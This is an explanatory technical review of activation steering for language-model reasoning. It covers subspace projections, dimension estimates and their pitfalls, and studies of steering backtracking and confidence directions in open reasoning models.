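# Steering language-model reasoning through low-dimensional subspaces: robustness, control and interpretability

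## What does it mean to steer reasoning through a subspace?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. The prompt and the model's weights (the parameters learned in training) stay the same. Much of the early work concerned traits such as truthfulness, sentiment and refusal. More recently, researchers have applied the technique to reasoning, for instance to make a model recheck its work more often or reach an answer in fewer steps.

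Most of these interventions act on one direction, or a handful, out of the thousands in the model. A small set of directions spans a low-dimensional subspace. Researchers commonly claim that steering within such a subspace is more robust to disturbance, and that the finer control it offers over the path of reasoning is useful. Both claims are hard to judge without some background, partly because "low-dimensional" and "robust" each have several meanings.

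Steering requires access to a model's internals, so researchers mostly work with open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters. The models they steer are also mostly modest in size. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) steered models with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters, a typical range.

### Inside the model

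A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It predicts one token, appends it to the text and runs again on the longer text. In each run, the model turns every token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each token's vector separately.

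Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back, so that one layer amounts to:

new h = h + attention output + MLP output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. At any depth it equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. Its value for one token at one layer is called an activation, or hidden state. An activation contains hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in the largest.

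Steering is possible because each layer adds its output to a running sum. If a researcher adds a vector at layer 12, the later layers process it just as they process the output of an earlier layer, and it stays in the sum unless one of them cancels it. Attention carries the vector's effects to later tokens. The vector may also change which token the model picks next, and the model then bases everything it writes afterwards on the changed text. A small vector added near the start of a long solution can therefore have large effects by the end.

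Elhage and colleagues also point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, adjust every matrix that interacts with it, and get exactly the same behaviour. Since this gives no particular reason to expect an individual coordinate to mean anything, researchers look for directions, which usually mix many coordinates.

### Written and unwritten reasoning

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. Many models write one if the prompt asks for it. Developers train reasoning models to write long ones, usually by reinforcement learning. A program checks the final answer, and training makes the kinds of response that earned a reward more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1 in several stages of reinforcement learning and supervised training. It also trained smaller existing open models, of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters,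 to imitate R1. Steering experiments usually use these distilled models. Their chains of thought contain recognisable moves, such as trying an example, voicing doubt, or backtracking, where the model abandons or rechecks its current line of reasoning.

Some models can answer with or without a long chain of thought. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the Qwen3 family, in which a few tokens in the prompt switch the long chain of thought on or off.

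In latent reasoning, the model carries out several steps of computation in its hidden states without writing them down. *Coconut* and *CODI*, the two systems that *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) examines, feed the last hidden state back in as the next input for a fixed number of steps before ordinary text resumes. This is attractive because a hidden state can hold much more information than a token. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) calculates that a token carries about 15 bits, while a hidden state of 2,560 numbers at 16 bits each has room for 40,960, some 2,700 times as much, though a model need not use that capacity. Steering can act on hidden states whether or not the reasoning is written out, but without a written chain there is no text in which to look for its effect on the steps.

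### Directions, subspaces and projections

An activation of D numbers is a point in a D-dimensional space, or equivalently an arrow from the origin to that point. A direction is an arrow of length 1. A subspace is the set of all points that can be reached by multiplying each of a few directions by any number and adding the results. If no direction is a combination of the others, the directions are independent, and the subspace's dimension is the number of directions.

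The projection of an activation onto a subspace is the part of the activation that lies in the subspace. The rest lies in the complement, which contains all directions at right angles to the subspace.

Suppose the residual stream had only three numbers and a token's activation were h = (2, 1, 2). Let the subspace be the first two coordinates. The projection is (2, 1, 0) and the remainder is (0, 0, 2). The squared length of h is 4 + 1 + 4 = 9 and that of the projection is 4 + 1 = 5, so the subspace holds 5/9 of the squared length. *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace* (Fang, Thai and Lei, 2026) calls this fraction the projection energy.

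Five ninths of the squared length is less than the two thirds that a random plane in three dimensions would hold on average. A random k-dimensional subspace of a D-dimensional space holds k/D of the squared length on average, which is less than 1 percent for 32 directions out of 4,096. A projection energy means little without that baseline. Experimenters have a similar reason to run a random-subspace control, which repeats an intervention with the same number of randomly chosen directions, matched in size.

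Real directions do not line up with the coordinates, so we need a formula to calculate the projection. The projection of h onto a direction v is (v·h)v, where the dot product v·h multiplies matching coordinates and sums the results. For example, the projection of h onto v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 is (1.5, 1.5, 0). To project h onto several directions at right angles to one another, we set them side by side as the columns of a matrix U and compute Ph, where P = UUᵀ.

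### Four ways to intervene

Nearly everything researchers do to a subspace is a version of one of four operations. In the table, P projects onto the first two coordinates, v is the first coordinate direction (1, 0, 0), and s is an activation from another run.

| Operation | New activation | Settings | (2, 1, 2) becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a vector | h + αv | α = 3 | (5, 1, 2) |
| Remove a component | h − (v·h)v | none | (0, 1, 2) |
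| Amplify a projection | h + λPh | λ = 0.5 | (3, 1.5, 2) |
| Patch a component | h + P(s − h) | s = (4, 0, 7) | (4, 0, 2) |

Steering with a single vector v adds the same αv to every activation, regardless of the activation's original value. α sets the steering strength, and a negative α steers in the opposite direction. Steering with k directions adds α₁v₁ + … + αₖvₖ, and *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) treats the usual single vector as the special case k = 1.

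Removal subtracts whatever component an activation has along v, so every activation ends up with the value zero along v. For a whole subspace, the formula is h − Ph. Subtracting a fixed vector is a different operation, although people often call both "negative steering". With α = −3, it would take the first coordinate of h from 2 to −1, whereas removal would set it to 0. According to *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, addition tests whether the directions are sufficient to produce a behaviour, and removal tests whether they are necessary for it.

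Amplifying strengthens whatever the activation already has inside the subspace and leaves the complement alone. Fang and colleagues, who amplify a subspace they associate with logical reasoning, use a variant that fixes the length of the push at λ times the length of the whole activation:

h + λ‖h‖ · Ph/‖Ph‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h. If the subspace holds 1 percent of the squared length of h, the projection Ph is a tenth as long as h. At the same λ, this variant then adds a vector ten times as long as the one added in h + λPh. Steering strengths from different papers therefore can't be compared without checking the formula each paper uses.

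Patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the first prompt and stores an activation, then runs the second with the stored activation in place of its own. If the model now answers "Paris" where it would have answered "Rome", the replaced activation matters for recalling where a landmark is. Subspace patching replaces only the part of the activation inside the subspace, which is why the third coordinate in the table stays at 2. The two runs can also come from different models. Zhu and colleagues, for example, exchange a component between a model and a further-trained version of it while both process the same tokens. Patching is mostly used to locate information,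 because using it to control a model in use would awkwardly require a source run for every input.

The formulas do not specify where or when to apply them. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) surveys more than 130 papers and describes a wide range of choices. Methods may act at one layer or nearly all of them, and on every generated token or only the last token of the question, in the hope that the effect will spread from there. Fang and colleagues use a held-out development set to pick one layer and one strength for each pairing of model and benchmark, and steer only while the model writes its chain of thought.

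### Where the directions come from

The commonest recipe is difference in means. Collect activations from examples that show a behaviour and from examples that do not, average each set, and subtract:

v = (mean over examples with the behaviour) − (mean over examples without it)

The cleanest contrasts come from pairs that differ only in the behaviour of interest. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, attach two answers to the same question, one that matches the behaviour and one that does not. Such pairs are rarely available for reasoning, because a chain of thought that backtracks has no counterpart that is identical except for the backtracking. Venhoff and colleagues instead used GPT-4o to label the passages in which each behaviour occurs, then subtracted the average activation over the full dataset from the average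 over those passages. The resulting vector also includes any other differences between the two sets. If backtracking is more common on hard problems, for example, part of the "backtracking" vector may encode difficulty.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds, without labels, the direction along which a set of activations varies most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. The first few directions span the principal subspace. Some researchers run PCA on the differences between paired examples and use the first component as a steering vector. However, Wehner and colleagues note that the direction with the most variance need not be the one that separates the two sets of examples. The largest variation in a set of solutions might reflect their subject matter.

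A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from an activation h. A linear probe computes w·h + b and checks whether the result is above zero. Researchers can reuse w as a steering direction, but it only indicates which way to move the activation, not how far. A probe can also predict the property accurately using information that the later layers never use.

In practice, researchers combine these methods. Zhu and colleagues build an eight-dimensional subspace from a difference in means and the seven directions that capture most of the remaining variation. They compare it with PCA and random subspaces of the same size. Manifold Steering computes a difference in means and projects that vector onto a principal subspace before using it.

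### What "low-dimensional" can mean

The experimenter chooses how many directions an intervention uses, which is eight in that example. This number is informative about the model only if the experimenter also tries more directions and finds that they add little. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* instead treats "steering dimensionality" as a property of the behaviour, and aims to establish it by testing both addition and removal.

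The number of principal components needed to account for most of the variance is a property of the activations, whether or not anyone steers them. It depends on what share of the variance is chosen as the cut-off, and there is no standard choice. *Data Representations' Study of Latent Image Manifolds* (2023) uses 90 percent, *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) uses 95 percent, and Fang and colleagues keep 98 percent in a preliminary step.

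Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed locally to describe a cloud of points, which may lie on a curved surface. *Intrinsic Dimension Correlation* (2024) gives the example of cities on a globe. PCA would find three dimensions in their positions, but latitude and longitude are enough to identify a city, so the intrinsic dimension is two. PCA gives the right answer only when the surface is flat. Estimators such as TwoNN, which *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023) applies to transformers, avoid this problem by using only the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours, over which most surfaces are nearly flat.

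Papers use the term "intrinsic dimensionality" differently. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* uses it for its count of principal components, while *Data Representations' Study of Latent Image Manifolds* distinguishes intrinsic dimensionality from the number of principal components and measures both.

A small value for one of these numbers does not imply a small value for the others. A single steering vector may work well in a model whose activations spread over hundreds of principal components. A behaviour may depend on a direction with so little variance that a 95 percent cut-off excludes it. A low intrinsic dimension does not justify straight-line steering either, because adding a vector can push an activation off the curved surface where the model's own activations lie. Curved-path steering tries to avoid this.

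### What "robust" can mean

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, a philosophical analysis of the term in machine learning, argue that nothing is robust without qualification. A target is robust to changes in something else, over a stated range of changes and within a stated tolerance. For steering, at least four kinds of change are in play:

- noise in the activations, where the experimenter adds random numbers to hidden states;
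- rewording, where the question keeps its meaning and changes its phrasing;
- tuning choices, such as the layer, the strength, the number of directions and the examples behind them;
- a change of task or model, as when a vector from mathematics problems goes to work on logic puzzles.

Working in a small subspace should help against random noise. Such noise spreads evenly over all D dimensions, so only about k/D of its squared length falls inside a k-dimensional subspace, and a method that reads or corrects activations only within that subspace ignores nearly all of it. This argument does not apply to rewording, because a new phrasing shifts activations systematically, and that shift can fall inside the subspace.

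Robustness to tuning is a separate property, because it concerns changes to the intervention rather than to the question. A method may work well on reworded questions at the strength its developers chose but fail at twice that strength.

Applying a steering direction to a new task tests whether it depends on features the original examples shared besides the behaviour. Transferring it to a new model is more fundamentally difficult because the coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary. A vector from one model has no particular meaning in another, and often has the wrong number of entries. Researchers can usually reuse the method for finding the direction by running it again on the new model's activations, but success then shows only that the method is robust, not that the original direction is.

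When testing robustness, the choice of which quantity should stay stable matters as much as the kind of change. Accuracy may hold steady while the steering effect varies widely from question to question, or the reverse. An intervention of strength zero adds no instability under any of the four tests, so a claim of robustness means little without evidence that the intervention has an effect.

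## Does multi-step reasoning occupy only a few dimensions?

By most estimates, activations during reasoning occupy few dimensions, often around ten in models whose residual stream has thousands. Manifold Steering, for example, relies on ten principal components that explain about 70 percent of the variance. But ordinary text gives similarly low figures, and the estimates depend heavily on which activations are included. A count of dimensions also doesn't measure what any direction does, so a low count doesn't show that a few directions carry out the reasoning or that steering can ignore the rest.

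### Estimating dimension from distances

Suppose points spread evenly over a d-dimensional surface. The number of points within distance r of any one of them grows as r^d. Doubling r takes in twice as many points on a line, four times as many on a sheet, and 1,024 times as many in ten dimensions. In ten dimensions, then, most of a point's neighbours sit at nearly the same distance from it, while on a line their distances differ a lot. A nearest-neighbour estimate works backwards from those distances to d:

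1. For each activation, find its k nearest neighbours and record the distances r₁ to rₖ, from nearest to farthest.
2. For each neighbour j except the farthest, compute log(rₖ/rⱼ).
3. Average these logarithms over all neighbours and all activations.
4. Take the reciprocal of the average.

This works because, among points spread evenly out to distance rₖ, the fraction closer than r is (r/rₖ)^d, so log(rₖ/r) averages 1/d. An average of 0.1 therefore gives ten dimensions.

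The choice of k sets the scale of the measurement. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, explain that noise distorts the estimate at very small scales and curvature distorts it at large ones. They vary k and look for a range over which the estimate barely changes.

Principal component analysis (PCA) can count more dimensions than a nearest-neighbour estimate when the activations lie on a curved surface, as with the cities on a globe. But PCA also returns directions that a researcher can steer along, whereas a nearest-neighbour estimate returns only a number. On a curved surface, the eight or ten directions along the surface at one point may not be the ones that matter at another.

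### Reasoning compared with ordinary text

A low dimension estimate for reasoning is hard to interpret without an estimate for text that involves no particular reasoning. Cheng and colleagues provide this comparison. They ran 20-token snippets from books, Wikipedia and a general text collection through five models of 6.5 to 8 billion parameters, and estimated the dimension of the last token's activation across 10,000 snippets at a time. The estimates were on the order of ten, in a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions.

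In *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) recorded the last token's activation in each layer at every step as models generated answers. They tested Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on prompts from the "Other" category of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of general knowledge. They estimated the dimension of each response's activations separately, using 20 neighbours and a refined estimator that also considers the distances between neighbours. The estimated dimension fell with layer depth and often ended below ten.

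They contrast this with the models' vocabulary embeddings, the fixed starting vectors for all tokens, whose estimated dimension stays close to the full width of the model. I would expect some gap whatever the model was doing, because a single response covers far fewer subjects and languages than the whole vocabulary. One of their controls is also hard to interpret. They shuffled the order of tokens within each trajectory and recomputed the dimension, but the estimator ignores order, so shuffling the recorded activations could not have changed the result.

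Ma and colleagues themselves found that low dimension alone does not pick out good reasoning. Models with lower-dimensional trajectories did not consistently score higher on benchmarks, and some scored lower. They therefore combined three quantities:

score = log(D_world) × V / exp(0.1 × D_stim)

D_world is the dimension of the vocabulary embeddings, D_stim is the dimension of the responses, and V is an "information volume" that grows as activations spread out. Across models, the rank correlation between this score and benchmark results exceeded 0.9. The paper describes the score as correlational. Model size is one possible confounder, because the formula for V includes the width of the residual stream, and wider models are usually larger and better at benchmarks. The paper discusses robust and brittle reasoning, but it compares the score with benchmark accuracy, which does not test robustness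 to rewording or noise.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, estimated the dimension using 50 arithmetic word problems from the GSM8K benchmark. They used at most 30 generated tokens per problem, pooled all the activations from a layer, and applied the four steps above with k = 20. In Qwen3-8B-Base, their main model, the dimension dipped in the middle layers. Thirty tokens usually cover only the start of a solution, since even the one- or two-sentence explanations that another group generated for GSM8K averaged 94 tokens.

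The three studies disagree about which layers have low dimension. Cheng and colleagues found that dimension peaks in the intermediate layers, Zhang and colleagues found that it dips there, and Ma and colleagues found that it falls with depth. Each study measured a different kind of point cloud (separate snippets, 50 pooled openings, single responses), which may explain much of the disagreement. But Cheng and Zhang's groups both read their opposite patterns as signs that the model is forming abstract representations. Cheng and colleagues also found that scrambling the words of the text lowered the dimension in the middle layers, and that the dimension rose over the course of training. A low dimension can evidently mean that the model has found little structure to process.

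### Does the dimension change from step to step?

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, found that the number of dimensions in a model's next-token predictions stays roughly constant as solutions get longer. They ran Qwen3-32B on 4,407 GSM8K problems with human-written solutions of at least 100 tokens, and counted how many principal components captured 80 percent of the variance in the log-probabilities the model gave to possible next tokens. Four other methods, including two nearest-neighbour estimators, gave the same result.

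The result supports a theory in which a chain of thought splits one hard choice into a series of easier ones. The predicted error at each choice depends on the dimension, so the calculation is simpler if the dimension stays steady. For steering, a comparison with a prompt that made the model answer immediately is more informative. The dimension was similar with and without the worked solution, but the model's confidence in its next token was much higher within a worked solution.

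These measurements are of the model's output, after the last layer, while most steering acts on earlier layers. The dimensions could also change from step to step even if their number stays constant, so ten directions fitted to the first step of a solution may not suit the fifth.

### Fewer trainable parameters

Another recent result sounds like strong support for low-dimensional reasoning, but it concerns weights. Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, asked how many parameters a model must adjust in order to learn a task from a given style of solution. They used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes a weight matrix W and trains a correction to it:

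new W = W + BA

B and A are thin matrices whose shared inner size, the rank r, limits how complicated the correction can be. Prasad and colleagues trained Gemma 3 models of 1 and 4 billion parameters on GSM8K with 14 styles of solution, varied the number of trainable parameters, and recorded the smallest number needed to reach a shared training-accuracy threshold. They call this number the intrinsic dimension.

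For the 4-billion-parameter model, solutions written as Python programs needed 1.5 million parameters and short explanations needed 3.9 million. Inserting two irrelevant steps into the short explanations raised the figure to 533 million. Styles that needed fewer parameters generally produced better accuracy on test problems, with a rank correlation of 0.93 for the larger model and 0.75 for the smaller. On a set of puzzles about rotating cubes, number sequences and counting rectangles, however, answering directly without writing out the steps needed the fewest parameters and worked best.

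That is useful evidence about which solutions are easy to learn from. It doesn't show how many directions activations occupy, and Prasad and colleagues distinguish their measure from the dimension of a data manifold. The number of trainable parameters and the number of directions can't be converted into each other. For example, a rank-one correction to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 8,192 trainable parameters, but everything it adds to the matrix's output lies along one direction. Later layers can then turn that change into changes along many directions.

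### How a cloud can look smaller than it is

Even leaving weights aside, the low estimates for activations could be too low. In ten dimensions, halving the typical distance to a neighbour requires about 1,024 times as many points. In a small sample, even the nearest neighbours are far away, so the assumption that points are evenly spread no longer holds and estimates tend to be too low, especially when the true dimension is high. PCA also has a hard limit, since N points can vary in at most N − 1 dimensions. Zhang and colleagues had at most 1,500 activations per layer.

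Those 1,500 are not independent either, because consecutive tokens share nearly all of their context. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out how misleading this can be in an extreme case. They considered a random walk in which every step goes in a fresh random direction, in a space with far more dimensions than there are steps. Such a walk has no low-dimensional structure at all. Yet for a long walk, the share of variance in the kth principal component is

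6 / (π²k²)

The first component captures about 60 percent of the spread, the first two about 80 percent, and the first twelve about 95 percent. Roughly speaking, the early points are close together and far from the late ones, so a line from the beginning to the end captures most of the spread.

Nearest-neighbour estimates fail on the same example. Random steps in a very high-dimensional space are almost at right angles to each other. By Pythagoras, two points m steps apart are therefore about √m step-lengths apart, so doubling the radius around a point takes in four times as many points, as it would on a two-dimensional surface. With k = 20, the four-step procedure gives an estimate of about 2.4, however many dimensions the walk explores.

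Real activations change sharply from token to token, unlike a random walk. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein show that the effect fades when a strong enough pull towards the centre makes successive points nearly independent. We don't know how much of the effect remains in a chain of thought, but it probably depends on the layer. The effect should be stronger for activations averaged over whole reasoning steps, because these change more smoothly.

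*High Dimensional Random Walks Can Appear Low Dimensional* (2017) fits principal components to the first half of a walk and measures the variance they capture in the second half. This simple check largely removes the illusion of low dimensionality. For nearest-neighbour estimates, one could exclude neighbours from the same stretch of text. Zhang and colleagues searched for neighbours among all the other activations in the layer, including those from the same response, and Ma and colleagues searched only within a single response.

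### What the largest directions contain

A correct count of dimensions does not show what varies along them. To investigate this, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Reasoning*, used GPT-5 to write 30 logical arguments of 8 to 16 steps, then rewrote them across 20 topics and in English, Chinese, German and Japanese, keeping the logic fixed. They ran the arguments through six models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and averaged the final-layer activations over the tokens in each step. They then compared arguments that shared a logical structure, a topic or a language. The table gives the range of average similarity across the six models.

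| What they compared | Same logic | Same topic | Same language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the activations | 0.21–0.44 | 0.24–0.46 | 0.74–0.89 |
| Change from one step to the next | 0.15–0.19 | 0.06–0.08 | 0.07–0.09 |
| Curvature of the path | 0.46–0.58 | 0.10–0.13 | 0.12–0.17 |

An activation's position depends mostly on the language of the text. The first principal components of activations like these would probably separate Chinese from German. Logic shows up more clearly in how activations move, although the similarity is still small, at 0.15 to 0.19. When the researchers shuffled the order of the steps in one model, the similarity in position remained, but the other two similarities fell almost to zero. Some of the apparent effect of logic may come from sentence form, since arguments with the same logical structure tend to have their "if" and "therefore" sentences in the same places.

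Wording is likely to dominate most in the final layer, because the model is about to choose a word. Zhang and colleagues offer some evidence that the middle layers differ. They trained probes to recognise abstract patterns such as ABBA from what each layer adds to the residual stream, then tested them on a different set of words. These probes did best on the middle layers, where probes for the visible token's identity did worse. A principal subspace from the middle of a model may therefore contain more logic than one from the end, but this has to be checked for each layer. Pooling activations from different points in a response also adds variance from token position, which the checks should cover too.

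### Large variance and causal effect

Suppose the directions did contain reasoning, and the estimates were right. Variance would still be a poor guide to which of them do the work. Imagine that the later layers compute a score from two coordinates of an activation:

score = 0.05a + 2b

Suppose a score equals 0.05a + 2b, where a and b are uncorrelated and have variances of 100 and 1. PCA puts 99 percent of the variance in the first direction, a. But a contributes 0.05² × 100 = 0.25 to the variance of the score, while b contributes 2² × 1 = 4. The direction that PCA would discard therefore accounts for 94 percent of the variance in the score. Ranking directions by variance gives the same order as ranking them by effect only if the later layers are about equally sensitive to all of them, which PCA does not test. Some trained steering vectors do lie in low-variance directions.

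A direction may be necessary even if it has no variance. If every activation has the same value along it, PCA leaves it out, but later layers may depend on that value, so removing it could break the model.

Testing whether reasoning depends on only a few dimensions requires an intervention. One would keep the part of each activation inside the principal subspace, replace the rest with its average, and see whether the model can still solve problems. Then one would do the reverse, and repeat both tests with random subspaces of the same dimension. Zhang and colleagues intervened on whole components instead. Skipping middle layers disturbed later computation most, and in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, accuracy fell fastest when they removed the attention heads that their analysis had linked to combining information. These results give good reason to think that the middle layers matter for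 reasoning, but they don't show whether the reasoning in those layers uses ten directions or a thousand.

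## Can a single direction control backtracking and the length of reasoning?

A single direction can control each of these, at least in open models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Adding one vector to the residual stream makes these models backtrack more or less often, and adding a similar vector makes their chains of thought longer or shorter. The backtracking direction is not unique, since two vectors at almost exactly right angles can change backtracking by about the same amount. Some of the reported accuracy gains from reducing backtracking depend on restrictive test settings.

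### Vectors for labelled behaviours

Venhoff and colleagues needed labelled examples of each behaviour to compute a difference in means. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 500 tasks in ten categories, from mathematical logic to lateral thinking, and distilled DeepSeek-R1 models answered them in at most 1,000 tokens each. GPT-4o split every chain of thought into passages and gave each passage one of six labels. Two of the labels, restating the task and deducing, apply to almost any model's answers, so the researchers steered only the other four: backtracking, expressing uncertainty, testing examples and recalling knowledge. For example, GPT-4o labelled "Wait, perhaps it refers to something that displays cities" as backtracking in an answer to a riddle about something that has cities but no houses.

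For each labelled passage, they averaged the activations of up to ten tokens, beginning with the token just before the passage. That token matters because the model predicts the passage's first word from its activation there. They then rescaled every vector to the length of the average activation, which makes the steering strong.

The layer for each vector was chosen by estimating how much adding the vector there would change the model's next-token prediction. This method, called attribution patching, multiplies the vector by the gradient of the prediction, which avoids a separate run for every layer and passage. The chosen layer was the one with the largest estimated effect, excluding early layers where the vectors mostly resembled particular tokens. This was layer 12 for all four behaviours in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, layers 15 to 18 in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model,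 and layers 24 to 29 in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Adding a vector could change the prediction substantially without having the intended effect, so the choice of layer still needed a steering test.

In that test, on 50 new tasks, adding the vector for backtracking, uncertainty or example testing raised the share of tokens that showed that behaviour, and subtracting it lowered the share. This pattern held across the models. However, both the vectors and the scores depend on GPT-4o's labels, so a consistent labelling mistake would go unnoticed. The scores also measure how much a model backtracks, not whether backtracking helps it.

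The vectors mostly pointed in different directions, but those for uncertainty and backtracking overlapped moderately. Such overlap is one reason some researchers steer with sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into many separate features. Fang, Wang and colleagues argue in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* that individual strategies are difficult to control because concepts are entangled.

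### A direction the base model already has

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether training a model to reason creates the backtracking direction by comparing Llama-3.1-8B with the reasoning model that DeepSeek trained from it. The reasoning model answered 300 prompts, GPT-4o marked the backtracking sentences, and both models then read the same text. The researchers computed one difference-in-means vector from each model's activations at layer 10. The most effective vectors came from tokens 8 to 13 places before the backtracking began, usually near the start of the previous sentence, so whatever they represent is present before the model writes "Wait".

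Both vectors made the reasoning model backtrack more, by similar amounts, but neither made the base model backtrack. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already represents something relevant, and that during reasoning training later layers learned to use it for backtracking. Vectors can be transferred between the two models because one began as a copy of the other, so their coordinates still roughly line up.

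The experiment measured backtracking as the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm", so a vector could raise that share simply by promoting those words. After the last layer, a model multiplies the final activation by an unembedding matrix W, which has one row per token, to score each possible next token. Because the residual stream is a running sum, a vector v added at layer 10 can directly add Wv to these scores. To test for this effect, Ward and colleagues computed Wv and averaged its entries for all tokens containing "wait" or "but". For the base model's layer-10 vector, the average was not significantly above zero. Vectors from later layers did promote these tokens directly, but they were worse at inducing backtracking.

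The test rules out only a direct effect of the vector on the probability of "Wait". The vector must still make "Wait" more likely, or the count would not rise, but it has to do so through the later layers. This fits the failure in the base model, whose later layers never had that training.

The backtracking vector increased backtracking more than any of the controls, which were the average activation, scaled-up activations, the vectors for deducing and for restating the task, and random noise. But noise also noticeably increased the number of "Wait"s while the text stayed coherent, so a modest rise in backtracking is weak evidence that a direction has anything to do with it.

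Keyword counts can also overstate backtracking. GPT-4o judged 63 percent of sentences containing "wait" to be backtracking without steering, but only 48 percent at the two highest steering strengths. Some of the measured increase may therefore be extra uses of the word without the behaviour. When the researchers read sentences themselves, they judged about 83 percent to be backtracking. Other studies use looser rules. *The Value Axis* (2026), which examines a direction representing whether a model is on the right track, counts an entire solution as backtracking if it contains any of 13 phrases, including "Actually". By that rule, 1,584 of 4,550 solutions to competition problems counted as backtracking.

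Ward and colleagues found the direction active in much of the unsteered text they examined, including places with no backtracking nearby. The model also sometimes backtracked where the direction was inactive. They suspect that the direction is one of several triggers for backtracking.

### Confidence and commitment

*On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, by Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), reports two such triggers in three 32-billion-parameter models. (This is a different group from the Cheng and colleagues who measured the dimension of ordinary text.) The paper studies answer proposals, which are sentences where the model arrives at a candidate answer and could plausibly stop. The models made about eight proposals per solution, even though in 87 percent of solutions every proposal gave the same answer. A word such as "Wait" or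 "But" came immediately after 52 to 62 percent of non-final proposals, compared with 2 percent or less of final ones.

The commitment direction is the average activation at final proposals minus the average at earlier ones. The confidence direction is the average activation for high-confidence proposals minus the average for low-confidence ones. To measure confidence, the researchers added an unfinished sentence after each proposal for the model to complete with its confidence from 0 to 9, then computed the expected digit from the model's probabilities.

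The table shows the effect of steering a single token. The middle columns give the change in the probability that a backtracking word comes next. The last column gives the gap in stated confidence between adding and subtracting the direction. The researchers built each direction separately from five benchmarks, and the table reports the best results.

| Model | Direction | Added | Subtracted | Gap in stated confidence |
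|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | Commitment | −0.30 | +0.26 | 1.1 |
| Olmo 3 32B | Confidence | −0.22 | +0.36 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | Commitment | −0.24 | +0.40 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | Confidence | −0.22 | +0.42 | 4.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Commitment | −0.38 | +0.43 | 0.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Confidence | −0.34 | +0.40 | 6.1 |

The two directions control backtracking about equally well, but they are nearly orthogonal. Their cosine similarity averages 0.028 and never exceeds 0.122 in the layers compared, while random directions in a space of about 5,000 dimensions would typically have an absolute similarity of around 0.014. Noise in the estimate of the confidence direction can't explain the low similarity, because the versions from different benchmarks had similarities of at least 0.85 with one another.

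How can unrelated directions do the same thing? Suppose the later layers compute a tendency to stop from two coordinates of the activation:

tendency to stop = a + b

Raising a by 1 has the same effect as raising b by 1, although the two directions are at right angles. Several directions can therefore control backtracking, even if it depends on a single decision. A vector that controls backtracking need not be the only one that does, and removing it could leave the others intact.

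In this case, the confidence and commitment directions seem to act at different stages. The confidence direction works best in the middle layers, and in Olmo the unembedding matrix links it to words like "flawless" at one end and "questionable" at the other. The commitment direction keeps its effect through the final layers. It corresponds to words like "However" and "But", and in Olmo also to the token that closes the chain of thought. Confidence steering changes both stated confidence and backtracking, while commitment steering has little effect on stated confidence. Most likely, confidence feeds into the decision whether to backtrack, and commitment lies closer to the choice of the next word.

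Cheng and colleagues tested whether the confidence direction merely encodes position in the solution or the probability of a backtracking word. Position was a possible explanation because models tend to be more confident later in a solution. When the researchers rebuilt the direction from high- and low-confidence proposals matched by position, it kept 89 percent of the effect on backtracking. A direction built from the probability of a backtracking word had little effect on stated confidence.

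Strong steering can still work through a direction that the model hardly uses, and the steering vectors in the table are as large as an average activation. In Olmo and Qwen, unsteered activations further along the confidence direction were more likely to come from final proposals, with rank correlations of 0.49 and 0.64. In the distilled model the correlation was zero, even though steering worked there too.

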